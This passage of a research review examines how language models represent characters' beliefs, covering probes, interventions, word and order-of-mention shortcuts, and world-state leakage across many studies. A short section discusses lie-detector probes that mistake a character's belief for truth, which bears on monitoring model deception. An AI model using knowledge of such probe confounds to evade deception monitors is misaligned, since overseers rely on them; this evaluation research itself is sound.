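| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat to the box, and John believes him | basket | 97% |
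| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | basket | 99% |

The two testimony stories are the most relevant here. The model kept giving the answer that suits an uninformed character, even though the character had been told the truth and believed it. The last row is odder, because GPT-3.5 attributed the false belief to the man who had moved the cat. Both he and John had since left the room, and the story described them as not knowing what had happened while they were away. A model that had only learned to associate such wording with looking in the wrong place would answer this way.

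The other changes test something else. The transparent bag mainly tests access itself, since Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, traced many of the failures to models not inferring what Sam can see, so those failures don't show how a model gets from access to belief. Ullman also used only one story per row, and the percentages measure the model's confidence in its next word, not how often it was right. On a different question about the transparent bag, an accidental double space changed the model's preferred answer.

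GPT-3.5 is now mainly of historical interest, but Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, tested 28 models released since May 2024 in a text game. Characters see objects being moved, leave the room and return, and the model must decide whether to give up half a point to tell a teammate what a container holds. Telling the teammate is worthwhile only if the teammate is wrong. Some teammates saw the last move and then left, and others missed two moves, the second of which undid the first. Both kinds believe the truth without having watched everything, so the access rule, which judges belief by what a character saw, would often misjudge them.

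Without written reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance, and the most recent ones matched the human participants. With written reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect. The successful models became less accurate when there were extra changes in what the characters knew, but extra irrelevant events had no consistent effect, which suggests that these models were tracking something like each character's information. Without written reasoning, the typical error was to tell a teammate something the teammate already knew. This resembles the children's mistake on true-belief tasks, but the models also volunteered information to opponents, so they may just tend to share information.

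### Who perceived what, and what they believe

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions to Beliefs*, measured the two steps separately. They took ToMi, an existing set of false-belief stories, and recorded which characters perceived each sentence. In a typical story, Ella and Lucas are in a cellar with some boots in a cupboard, Lucas leaves, and Ella moves the boots to the pantry. Lucas perceives every event except the move. The new dataset, Percept-ToMi, has 600 stories with one question each. Half the questions are about what a character believes, and half are about what one character thinks another believes.

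Jung and colleagues first asked eight models to list which characters perceived what each sentence of a story described. They then asked the belief question both with the story alone and with the correct list added. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Perceivers, false-belief stories | Belief from the correct list, false-belief stories | Belief from the story, false-belief stories | Belief from the story, true-belief stories |
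|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58.5 | 43.2 | 23.7 | 79.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 95.0 | 72.3 | 78.0 | 73.9 |
| GPT-4o | 92.5 | 86.3 | 90.4 | 64.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 79.8 | 72.4 | 29.0 | 73.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 88.6 | 38.4 | 27.7 | 89.4 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 73.3 | 10.4 | 12.7 | 69.0 |
| Llama-3 70B Instruct | 71.8 | 32.0 | 80.3 | 45.4 |
| Mixtral 8x22B Instruct | 91.7 | 60.7 | 59.7 | 74.3 |

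On false-belief stories, the models correctly identified which characters perceived what a sentence described 81% of the time on average, but answered only 50% of the belief questions correctly. Giving them the correct list of perceivers raised this only to 52%. Claude 3 Sonnet is the clearest case, with 88.6% on perceivers and 27.7% on beliefs. A probe for perceptual access would probably do well on a model like this, even though the model usually gets the belief wrong. Jung and colleagues conclude that the models could infer what characters perceived but had trouble inferring beliefs from it.

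The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the perception score gives every sentence equal weight. A model that makes one mistake on the twelve-sentence story about the boots still scores 92%, even if the mistake is about who saw Ella move the boots, which is the only fact that matters.

Adding the list may have changed which location Llama-3 70B preferred rather than how well it inferred beliefs. With only the story, the model did much better on false beliefs (80.3%) than on true ones (45.4%), like the children in Fabricius's studies. With the list, it scored 32.0% on false beliefs and 81.0% on true ones. The correct answer is the object's original location in the false-belief stories and its final location in the true-belief ones, so a shift in preference from the earlier location to the later one would produce both results. GPT-4o also did better on false beliefs than on true ones,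 perhaps because it had learned that someone in such a story is usually wrong, which would roughly match the critics' explanation for children.

When Jung and colleagues deleted every sentence describing something the character being asked about had not perceived, accuracy on false beliefs rose to at least 97% for all five models they tested this way. They attribute the earlier errors to weak inhibitory control, the ability to suppress irrelevant information. This may be part of the explanation, but the deletion also removes the need to reason about belief. Once the story omits the move to the pantry, the model can answer correctly by saying where the boots are in the shortened story.

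The second dataset, Percept-FANToM, uses conversations that characters leave and rejoin. In the true-belief versions, the others tell the returning character what they discussed, so the dataset includes testimony. The models identified the listeners of an utterance with 93% accuracy on average, while the best belief score on the false-belief versions was 1.7%. These numbers aren't comparable, because the belief score requires correct answers to five types of question about the same piece of information. A model that got each type right 80% of the time, independently, would score only 33%.

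### How a model uses access to reach an answer

A model's answers alone can't establish whether access feeds into belief inside it. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, investigated this with interchange interventions, mainly on Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They needed pairs of coherent stories that differ in one element. BigToM rarely provides such pairs, so they created CausalToM by filling four templates from lists of 103 characters, 21 objects and 23 states.

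In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model must then say what Bob or Carla believes is in one of the containers. Some versions add sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions. Carla cannot observe Bob's actions." If the character neither filled the container nor saw it filled, the correct answer is "unknown". Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered 95% of questions correctly without the visibility sentences and 92% with them.

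The model appears to use a small part of the activation vector to label each character, object and state with its position in the story. Bob is the first character, the bottle is the first object and beer is the first state, while Carla, the cup and coffee are all second. Prakash and colleagues call these labels ordering IDs, following earlier work. The IDs don't depend on the words themselves, so "tea" would have the same ID as "beer" if it were the first state instead.

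The model uses these labels in a lookback, an operation that resembles following a pointer in a computer program. It places one copy of a label, the address, at an earlier token beside information that may be useful later (the payload). It places another copy, the pointer, at a later token. When the pointer matches the address, an attention head brings the payload forward to the later token.

In the binding lookback, once the model has processed the word "coffee", that token carries the IDs of Carla and the cup as an address and the ID "second state" as a payload. When the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the IDs of Carla and the cup reach the final token as a pointer. This pointer matches the address at "coffee", and the model retrieves "second state".

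In the answer lookback, the retrieved ID itself becomes a pointer to the second state in the story, and the model uses it to retrieve the word "coffee".

The best evidence for this two-step process comes from copying the final token's activations from another story into the original run. In the other story, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, so the answer is "tea" and its ID is "first state". When the researchers copied activations from after layer 56, the model answered "tea", as expected if it had already retrieved the word. When they copied them from layers 34 to 52, it answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. That answer is hard to explain unless the activations contain "first state" and the model then looks up the first state in the original story.

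When the text specifies who can see whom, the model adds another step, called the visibility lookback. Prakash and colleagues took a story in which one character could not see the other character's actions, copied in activations from a version in which the character could, and measured how often the answer changed from "unknown" to the correct drink. Copying the activations of the visibility sentence worked in layers 10 to 23, while copying those of the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. Between those ranges, neither worked alone, but copying both sets worked from layer 10 onwards.

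They infer that the model creates a "visibility ID" at the visibility sentence and copies it to the later tokens as a pointer. Between layers 24 and 31, the two copies have to match, so replacing only one breaks the connection. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the whole process runs roughly as follows.

| Layers | Tokens | What the activations contain |
|---|---|---|
| 10–23 | visibility sentence | visibility ID |
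| 24–31 | visibility sentence, question and answer | matching copies of the visibility ID, used for the lookback |
| after 31 | question and answer | information retrieved by the visibility lookback |
| 20–34 | characters and objects in the story | their ordering IDs |
| 33–38 | states in the story | character and object IDs, with the state's ID |
| 34–52 | final token | ID of the state that answers the question |
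| after 56 | final token | the answer itself |

Access is therefore an intermediate variable in this model. The model represents access before selecting an answer, and changing that representation changes the answer. A successful probe for access could not have shown this. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct gave similar results.

### What the lookback experiments leave open

The CausalToM experiments do not establish that the model represents false beliefs, because the stories contain none. Each container is filled only once, so a character either knows what is in it or has no belief about it, and any drink given as the correct answer is the one actually there. The model could therefore answer correctly by giving the actual contents if the character had access and "unknown" otherwise. The prompt practically supplies this rule, since it includes the instruction that characters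 form beliefs only by acting or by observing an action.

Prakash and colleagues also ran some of the experiments on BigToM, which does include false beliefs. Swapping the activations of the sentence about noticing between the two versions of a story switched the answer to the other state, in layers up to about 17. Swapping the question's activations had the same effect after layer 26. The finding about access therefore extends to false beliefs, but the access rule predicts the same switch, because the other state is also the only wrong answer. The researchers call the BigToM results preliminary, and found that the answer's ordering ID was in quite different parts of the activation space in the two datasets.

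It is also unclear what the visibility lookback retrieves. Prakash and colleagues suspect it retrieves the ordering ID of the observed character, which the model could then use to find what that character did. In support of this, they found that the interventions were less effective when they blocked attention from the second visibility sentence to earlier sentences. But with only two characters, a simple signal that Bob knows about the other container would work just as well. Stories with three characters could distinguish these possibilities, because the model would need to know whose actions Bob saw. None of the three models could reliably answer the visibility questions in such stories, so the researchers didn't test the mechanism there.

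Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories, all of which the model answered correctly. The sample size is not a serious weakness, because if an intervention works in all 80 cases, its true success rate on similar stories is probably above 96%. The selection of stories matters more. The results describe how the model reaches right answers in a few fixed templates, but they don't explain its errors or establish that it would use the same process for a belief that came from a conversation.

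The testimony story would be better suited to the visibility swap. Suppose the coworker has told Noor about the almond milk, and a researcher then changes only the activations that encode whether she saw him pour it. Her belief should stay the same. If the model's answer still switches between almond and oat milk, it depends on what Noor saw even when her belief doesn't. Visibility swaps on asserted and derived beliefs, discussed below, are a step towards this test.

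## Words of absence and order of mention

In the standard stories, a probe could detect whether Noor saw the swap without using any information about Noor. The two versions of her story differ only in "sees" and "does not see", so the probe could rely on the word "not". It could also identify which milk is really in the pitcher from the order of mention, because oat milk comes first and almond milk last.

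### Words that mark absence

A single attention head can carry such a cue to the last token by copying a trace of "not" from the end of the story. A probe on that head would separate true-belief from false-belief stories perfectly, but the head might respond the same way to "the kettle does not whistle".

Zhu and colleagues found that heads in the first layers were uninformative and heads in the middle layers did best. This isn't evidence against word cues, because they took activations only at the last token. Before the first layer, that token's vector represents just the final word or full stop of the statement. Even the word "not" can be decoded there only after attention has moved information about it to that position.

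A writer can easily separate negation from absence:

| Last sentence of the story | a | Contains a negation |
|---|---|---|
| Noor sees her coworker swapping the milk. | 1 | no |
| Noor does not see her coworker swapping the milk. | 0 | yes |
| Noor keeps her eyes on the till until her coworker has finished. | 0 | no |
| Noor does not look away while her coworker swaps the milk. | 1 | yes |

A researcher could train a probe for perceptual access on the "sees" and "does not see" endings and test it on the endings about the till and about looking away. A probe that tracks negation would get every new item wrong, while one that tracks the meaning would get them right.

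Paraphrases also help with the simple reader described earlier, who takes "Aiko does not notice the wilted flowers" as a denial that the flowers have wilted. If the sentence is changed to "The wilted flowers escape Aiko's attention", which has no "not", that reader would accept "the vase contains wilted flowers", although Aiko still believes the flowers are fresh.

Another remedy is to keep the same words but change whom they apply to. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, used stories in which Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and "Carol sees Anna but not Ben". The model then completes "Carol thinks the cup is". Swapping the two names in the sentence about Carol reverses the correct answer without adding or removing a word.

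Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, ask about several people in one story. During an artillery exercise, a general is unaware of workers inside a building, while the platoon leader who targets it knows they are there. The story's words are the same whichever person the question is about, so a model can't tell from the presence of those words alone who knew about the workers beforehand.

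### What a classifier can do with the text alone

The usual test for word cues is to train a classifier on the text alone, without the model's activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a common version, which uses TF-IDF. This method counts how often each word occurs in a text and gives less weight to words that occur in most texts. The results go into the same kind of classifier as the probe. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) makes it a rule that a probe is evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both the text classifier and always guessing the most common label.

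A probe's accuracy can look much less impressive next to a simple word-based baseline. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), the best probe for emotions was right 63.6% of the time on a task where chance is 10%. But a classifier using only word counts reached 54.6%, and a probe on the embedding layer, which represents the tokens before any processing, reached 54.5%. The model's later layers therefore improved accuracy by only about 9 points over these baselines.

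A probe's overall advantage over text classifiers can also hide a category that the words alone predict just as well. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) used probes to classify the steps in models' written reasoning, and the probes beat the text classifiers overall. The exception was the step of breaking a problem into parts, where stock phrases gave word features a slight lead.

Probes sometimes outperform text baselines even when the wording is misleading. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tried to predict which capabilities a query requires, using 220 queries with deliberately misleading wording. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B got all three parts of the label right 60% of the time, compared with 36% to 39% for the text baselines.

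For belief probes, the derivation in the section on the two variables shows what to expect. Suppose a linear text classifier detects "not" in a BigToM story and nothing else:

| Label | Chance | Accuracy from "not" alone |
|---|---|---|
| True-belief or false-belief story | 50% | 100% |
| Four-way | 25% | 50% |
| Oracle | 50% | 50% |
| Protagonist | 50% | 50% |

The text alone separates true-belief stories from false-belief ones as well as any probe could, so a probe's success on that task in these data is not evidence that the model represents beliefs. On the four-way label, one word is enough to double the chance score, and the tone of the statement could account for much of the remaining accuracy. If tone identified the changed state in 80% of stories, the text alone would allow 80% accuracy on the four-way label, about the same as Zhu and colleagues' best head. Training a classifier on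 the statements without their stories would show how often tone identifies the changed state.

For the protagonist label, a linear text classifier is too weak a baseline. Its accuracy would stay near 50% even if it detected both a and s, so a probe will beat it whenever the activations contain any usable combination of the two. A fairer baseline would be a classifier that can multiply a cue in the story by a cue in the statement, such as "not" by "torn".

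A probe on the embedding layer at the last token will fail simply because that embedding contains nothing about the story. *Represented but misread* (2026), which studies authorship cues, instead averages the input embeddings of all the text's tokens. The average reflects which words occur but not their order. It should pick up tone better than word counts do, because related words tend to have similar embeddings, so a probe trained on "torn" and "crushed" may generalise to "ruined".

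Steele and colleagues report a probe result that seems to reflect a word cue. In "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", their probe used the activations at a colour word to detect whether that colour belonged to the belief or to reality, with perfect accuracy in layers 1 to 28 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Perfect accuracy at layer 1 suggests that the words "believes" and "in reality" are enough, since a single attention layer can carry information about them a few tokens forward. Their interventions, discussed below, indicate that the information the probe detected does not determine which perspective the model answers from.

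In *CARD*, Majumdar, Kögel and Bulling (2026) tested whether a belief probe relied on a phrase about ignorance. Some of the false-belief captions they gave to vision-language models contained a clause about what the character could not see. When they added the clause to true-belief captions, where it marked no change of perspective, probes trained to detect it stayed near chance. When they removed the clause and gave both classes the same view of the scene, the best accuracy stayed within 2 points of the original.

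Majumdar and colleagues conclude that the probe was not using the clause or the view, which seems right. But without them, the only remaining difference was in the text of the true and false statements about belief. The high accuracy shows that this difference is enough for the probe, but the probe could be responding to either the belief or the wording of the statements.

### Stories that balance wording and order

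A 2023 study by Sean Trott and others has the most careful set of stories for these two cues, with 192 new passages written to compare GPT-3 with people. In one of the 12 scenarios, David stores wine in the garage and goes out for snacks. While he is gone, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. David comes home and wants the wine. The passage ends "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the", and the model or person supplies the next word.

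In the true-belief version, David watches Marta move the wine and then goes out for snacks. Both versions therefore contain the words about leaving and returning, and only the timing of his absence differs. BigToM has no true-belief items in which the character leaves and returns. Wording is still a partial cue, since "watches" occurs only in the true-belief version and "while David is gone" only in the false-belief one.

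Each scenario has 16 versions, which vary the belief condition, the final sentence, the location mentioned first, and the location mentioned last, with two options for each. Each location appears exactly twice. When the fridge comes first, David takes a drink from it before he stores the wine. When the garage comes last, Marta moves the wine "into the fridge from the garage". A reader who always picks the first-mentioned location, or always the last, would score 50%.

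In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave these passages to 41 open-weight models from five families. For each passage, they calculated the log odds of the original location against the new one, which are positive when the model prefers the original. They then tested whether David's knowledge changed the log odds after controlling for the final sentence and the order of mention.

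David's knowledge affected the answers of 14 of the 41 models (34%), always in the right direction. Average accuracy was only 56.4%, and the best models, versions of OLMo 2 13B, reached 74.5%. The 613 people in the original study were right about 82.7% of the time. Accuracy rose by about 8 points for each tenfold increase in model size, and seven additional models, most with about 70 billion parameters, were all sensitive to David's knowledge. Trott and colleagues also used each model's log odds to predict the human answers. Adding David's knowledge improved the prediction for every model, so none fully accounted for how people responded to what David knew.

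These answers show that some open models respond to a character's knowledge when neither the order of mention nor the mere mention of someone leaving reveals it. They don't establish what a probe on the same models would detect. A probe could still pick up the word "watches", and with only 12 scenarios it would have little variety to learn from.

### "Thinks" and "looks for"

The wording of the final sentence had a large effect on answers. Both people and models named the original location more often after "David thinks" than after a sentence about where David goes or looks. This raises accuracy on false-belief passages, where the original location is correct, and lowers it on true-belief passages.

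*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) tests 17 models on the same passages and reports accuracies for OLMo 2 at the end of its main pretraining. The table converts these accuracies into the percentage of answers that name the original location. The difference between the belief conditions measures how much David's knowledge affects the model's answers.

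| OLMo 2 | "Goes to get": false belief | True belief | Difference | "Thinks": false belief | True belief | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25 | 23 | 2 | 29 | 25 | 4 |
| 7B | 4 | 0 | 4 | 56 | 31 | 25 |
| 13B | 54 | 10 | 44 | 94 | 81 | 13 |
| 32B | 83 | 25 | 58 | 98 | 65 | 33 |

With "thinks", the 13B model answers 94% of false-belief passages correctly, which would look like near-mastery on a test without true-belief items. But it also incorrectly gives the original location on 81% of the passages in which David watched the wine being moved. With "goes to get", its false-belief accuracy falls to 54%, but its answers depend much more on what David knows.

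Kouwenhoven and colleagues describe this as a crossover interaction between the verb and David's knowledge, but most of the pattern could also arise if "thinks" pushed every answer towards the original location by a similar amount. Accuracy would then rise where that location is correct and fall where it is not, even if the verb did not affect how the model processes David's knowledge. This explanation also fits the 7B model. It almost always names the new location after "goes to get", so David's knowledge can visibly change its answers only when something makes the two locations closer to equally likely.

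Trott and colleagues trace the effect to what "thinks" usually implies. People who are sure that the wine is in the fridge and that David is aware of it would normally say that he "knows" it is there. Saying that he "thinks" so suggests he may be wrong, and a model can learn this association from ordinary text. The size of the human effect was at the 49th percentile of the models' effects, but people were far more sensitive than any model to what David knew. A shift caused by "thinks" therefore doesn't by itself show that a model can't track beliefs.

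In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) followed the effect through training. They ran the 192 passages on saved checkpoints of OLMo 2 and of Pythia, an older family trained on much less text. Pythia models of every size stayed at chance. OLMo 2 13B improved late in pretraining. Its accuracy then dropped suddenly on true-belief passages with "thinks" and, at about the same time, rose on false-belief passages without "thinks". A general shift towards predicting the original location would produce both changes.

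Their most useful control replaces David with Marta in the final sentence. Marta moved the wine herself, so the answer is always the fridge. OLMo 2 13B still favoured the garage after "Marta thinks", and more strongly when David had missed the move. GPT-3.5 made a similar mistake about the man who moved the cat in Ullman's story. In both cases the model seems to respond to signs that the story is about a false belief, without attributing the belief to the right person.

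The model could report where the object started and ended, and it learned to do so before it did well on the belief questions, so it was not simply failing to track the events. It could also name the person who moved the object, but it tended to give the same name when asked who had put the object in its original place.

A probe could make the same mistake about Marta. To adapt the test, a researcher can keep the story, change only whose belief the label describes, and name that character in the statement. If the probe gives the same answer for David and Marta, it is responding to the kind of story rather than to a particular character's belief. The standard BigToM data don't allow this comparison because they have labels for only one character per story.

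Kouwenhoven and colleagues also tested the effect of changing activations in OLMo 2 7B Instruct. They subtracted the last token's activations for the "goes to get" passages from those for the matching "thinks" passages, and averaged the differences to get a "think vector". They then added this vector to the model's activations on a scenario left out of the average. In layers 10 to 12, adding it to "goes to get" passages raised accuracy on false beliefs and lowered it on true ones. Subtracting it had the opposite effect.

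This is direct evidence that the wording of the question changes the last token's activations, and that this change affects the answer. In steering experiments, adding a vector that represents "thinks" can improve false-belief answers without improving how well the model tracks who saw what, so papers should report true-belief results alongside any such improvement.

Verbs can also change how much the truth of a claim affects the answer. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) tested ten open-weight models on prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", where the answer is always yes. The prompts used 1,000 claims, half of them false, and 18 ways of expressing the belief. With "believe", the models were 28 points more accurate when the claim was true. The gap grew to 50 points with "vaguely remember", but with "seriously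 doubt" the models were 14 points more accurate when the claim was false.

Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models often check whether the claim is true instead of answering the question about the user. The reversal fits this explanation, since a model that checks facts should be more likely to confirm that a user doubts a claim when the claim is false. Telling the models not to check facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7% for the four positive belief verbs, including "think" and "believe", so the models could do the task.

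These prompts concern the user's own beliefs, and the effect may be much weaker for characters in stories. According to Nature Asia, newer models in the earlier study that introduced the test were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, but only 1.6% less accurate when the belief was someone else's.

Verbs are a confound when the belief examples contain "thinks" and the comparison examples don't. Zhu and colleagues' data avoid this by ending with a plain statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk". A simple check is to train on one verb and test on others, and one of the components that Steele and colleagues identified carried over from "believes" to "reckons" and "is convinced". Other changes in wording also affect probes. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that Bortoletto and colleagues found representations of other people's beliefs to be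 sensitive to prompt changes that should make no difference.

### Order of mention

In Noor's story, s is the same variable as whether the statement names the last-mentioned state, so order of mention alone is enough for perfect oracle accuracy. The number of mentions is also enough, because the story names oat milk three times and almond milk once.

Order of mention predicts the protagonist label only in combination with perceptual access. The rule "the last state if she saw, the first state if she didn't" gives the right answer in all four rows of the table. A model that always chose the last-mentioned state would score 100% on true-belief items and 0% on false-belief items. Mistral's scores of 95% and 33% lean in that direction, but a preference for the actual state of the world would produce the same pattern, and stories in the standard order can't distinguish the two preferences.

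Steele and colleagues randomised the order in which the painters act in their stories about Carol, so that the painter she sees acts last in half of the stories and first in the other half. They report the order gap, the difference in accuracy between the two halves. Qwen2.5-3B answered 87% of the 200 items correctly, but its order gap was 28 points. It was almost always right when the correct colour came last, but only about 73% of the time when it came first.

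A simple mixture reproduces these numbers. Suppose a model repeats the last colour on a fraction r of items and answers the rest correctly:

accuracy when the correct colour is last = 1

accuracy when the correct colour is first = 1 − r

order gap = r, and overall accuracy = 1 − r/2

With r = 0.28, the overall accuracy is 86%, one point below the observed figure. The model need not work this way, but the arithmetic shows that a model can have a strong recency bias and still score well on average. Pythia-2.8B showed a stronger bias, and its accuracy halved when the correct colour came first. At 7B, models from three families solved the task regardless of order.

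The gap also depends on the prompt. After four worked examples, Qwen2.5-3B again scored 87%, this time without depending on the order of mention. Its earlier result, which came from a bare prompt, therefore does not show the limit of its ability.

A larger model can still fall back on order when the task gets harder. Steele and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct what one character thinks another believes about an object's location. It scored between 57% and 65%, with an order gap of 60 to 70 points, so its accuracy was roughly 90% in one order and 30% in the other. The same model had scored 88% on a version about an object's colour. On the location task it was mostly guessing by position, although its average of about 60% could be mistaken for weak but real ability.

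Copying is a related shortcut. If a story mentions only one colour, a model can answer by repeating it. Steele and colleagues measured the effect with questions such as what Anna thinks Ben thinks about a cup. When the text mentioned only one colour, a 3B model scored 94%, almost entirely by copying. When the text also gave the cup's real colour, the model scored 28%, below the 50% expected from guessing between the two, because it tended to name the real colour.

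Other tests give less reason to worry about recency. Steele and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini that a character believed an object was one colour, then described someone painting it another. The model switched to the new colour 91% of the time when the character saw this happen, and kept the old colour 84% of the time when the character didn't. The new colour came last in both cases, so the model was not just repeating the last colour mentioned. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025) varied the distance between the misleading event and the rest of the story and found no significant recency bias. But that test measures the effect of distance, so a model could pass it and still favour the later of two answers.

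These order results are behavioural, so they bear on probes only indirectly. If a model's answer depends on which colour came last, information about order must reach the final token, and a probe there may be able to use it. But order-independent answers don't show that the information is missing from the activations. A 7B model may represent which state came last without using it to answer, and a probe trained on stories in the standard order could still rely on it completely.

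Writing that the coworker "pours almond milk into the pitcher in place of the oat milk" keeps the facts of Noor's story the same but mentions oat milk last. A researcher can easily measure a probe's order gap by training it on standard stories and testing it on reversed ones like this, ideally with each milk mentioned equally often, as in the wine stories. An oracle probe that relied on the last-mentioned state would fall from 100% to 0% accuracy. So would a protagonist probe that combined the last-mentioned state with whether Noor saw the swap. An oracle probe that kept its accuracy would have to be using something closer to the actual contents of the pitcher.

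## Leakage of the actual world state into belief probes

A belief probe may detect what is actually in Noor's pitcher instead of what she thinks is in it. This world-state leakage can come from the data or the model. If the characters in a dataset are usually right, a probe can score well just by detecting what is true. A model can also have a reality bias, meaning that its representation of a character's belief shifts towards the truth. Balancing true-belief and false-belief items corrects the data but does not remove any bias in the model.

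### When most of the beliefs are true

Suppose that 80% of the items in a dataset are true-belief items, and that a probe detects only whether a statement is true in the story. The protagonist and oracle labels match on every true-belief item and differ on every false-belief item. The probe therefore scores 100% on true-belief items and 0% on false-belief items:

0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 0% = 80%

If the protagonist label matches the truth of the statement in 80% of examples, a probe that detects only truth, not belief, reaches an overall accuracy of 80%, which looks respectable. Training on such data also favours this kind of probe. In a balanced dataset, the truth of a statement alone gives no information about the protagonist label. With an 80% match, a probe that assigns probability 0.8 to the label matching the truth lowers its average loss from 0.69 to 0.50.

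Imbalance also raises the 75% accuracy limit derived earlier for linear rules that use only perceptual access and statement type. Such a rule can get every true-belief item and half of the false-belief items right. If q is the share of true-belief items, the limit is therefore (1 + q)/2.

| Share of true-belief items | Accuracy from reality alone | Limit for a linear rule on a and s |
|---|---|---|
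| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 80% | 80% | 90% |
| 95% | 95% | 97.5% |

If 80% of the items are true-belief items, a probe could reach 90% accuracy while only guessing on the false-belief items. Papers should therefore report accuracy separately for each type. False-belief accuracy alone is not enough, because a probe that always answered the opposite of the truth would score 100% on those items.

In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) show how much a common label can inflate accuracy. They asked ten language models to label beliefs in stories, including whether each belief arose in a special context such as deception. The correct label was "neutral" for 91.81% of the beliefs, so always answering "neutral" scored 91.54% (averaged over stories). Five of the models scored lower than this, including GPT-5 at 88.83%, and the best model scored only 1.4 points higher. Bawatneh and colleagues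 therefore also report balanced accuracy, which gives each label equal weight.

The standard BigToM probing data contain equal numbers of true-belief and false-belief items, so a probe that tracks only the actual world state scores 50%. The accuracy gap between the two conditions gives a rough measure of leakage. If a probe tracks the actual world state on a fraction r of the items and is equally accurate in both conditions on the rest, the gap is r. For Zhu and colleagues' best protagonist head, which scored 80.7% on true-belief items and 76.2% on false-belief items, r would be about 5%. This estimate is crude, since false-belief items may be harder for other reasons.

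### Reality bias in models' answers

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, introduced the test described above, in which a model must confirm a belief that the user has just stated. They gave it to 15 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude 3 and Llama 3. The models were right 92.1% of the time when the belief was true but only 54.4% when it was false. When the false belief belonged to James or Mary instead of the user, they scored 80.7%.

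The "reality" in this test is what a model learned in training, which can be out of date. GPT-4o also failed to confirm a user's true belief about who had won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, because the news was too recent for the model. Stories like Noor's avoid this problem because the contents of her pitcher aren't in the training data. However, the actual contents are given in the story, so they can still influence the answer.

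People find it hard to set aside what they know when judging what someone else thinks, a similar bias that psychologists call the curse of knowledge. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Language Models*, Yongsatianchot (2026) repeated a classic experiment on this bias with language models. In every condition, GPT-5 gave almost all its probability to the answer that matched the character's belief, and it showed no bias. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini reasoned less well.

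The bias is still strong in many open-weight models when they speak as a character. In one scene from Zhang's (2026) *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse. The model plays someone who overhears them but doesn't know Spanish, and a companion asks what they said. Each scene has a twin that differs only in the hidden fact. Zhang measured the percentage of replies that used the scene's own fact, minus the percentage that named the twin's fact by chance.

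Across 11 open-weight models, this difference was 67 points for speech in an unknown language and 72 points for speech the character couldn't hear. When asked outside the role, ten of the models correctly answered in 87% to 100% of scenes that the character could not understand the language. Counting only the scenes they answered correctly, the difference was still 68 points.

Five of the six proprietary models in the study rarely leaked (9 points at most). However, a model that seems free of the bias in one prompt format may show it in another. Changing only the layout of the scene data raised Gemma-4-31B's leak for unheard speech from 0 to 62 points.

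A researcher could adapt the twin design for probes. Suppose Noor misses the swap, and the coworker pours in almond milk in one version and soy milk in the other, with both cartons on the counter in both. Noor has no reason to think the pitcher contains either one, so the probe's score for "the pitcher contains almond milk" should be the same in both versions. Any consistent difference would measure leakage. This test uses the activations directly, whereas a wrong answer could mean either that the model misrepresented the belief or that it represented the belief correctly but didn't use it.

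### Truth probes that follow a character's belief

Probes meant to detect truth can have the opposite problem and pick up someone's belief instead. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) examined methods that look for truth in a model's activations without using labels. The task was to say whether a review was positive or negative, and the researchers added sentences such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

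von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found that some supervised probes make a similar mistake. In one test, the model plays a character who privately holds a false belief, such as "Nora believes 7 × 6 = 13". The score is the probability that a probe ranks a true answer above a false one, so 0.5 is chance. On Llama 3.3 70B, four of the nine existing probes scored above 0.99, but a probe trained on plain true and false statements scored only 0.62.

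To address this, they added training questions for which the prompt instructs the model to give the wrong answer, so that truth no longer coincided with the likely or obedient answer. The new probe scored 1.00 on all three of their tests for confounds. But on Gemma 4 31B, an older probe was also nearly perfect on all three, yet scored 0.17 when both true and false answers followed a prompt that assigned a persona with false beliefs, so some other confound must have remained. Belief probes could have the same problem, since removing the correlation between belief and reality rules out only that confound.

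### Distributed Alignment Search

Steele and colleagues used interventions to find where a model separates belief from reality. Each text gives two colours for one object, as in "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The order of the two sentences is random. The model then completes one of three endings:

| Ending | Correct or usual answer |
|---|---|
| Anna thinks the cup is | blue |
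| In fact the cup is | red |
| The cup is | usually red |

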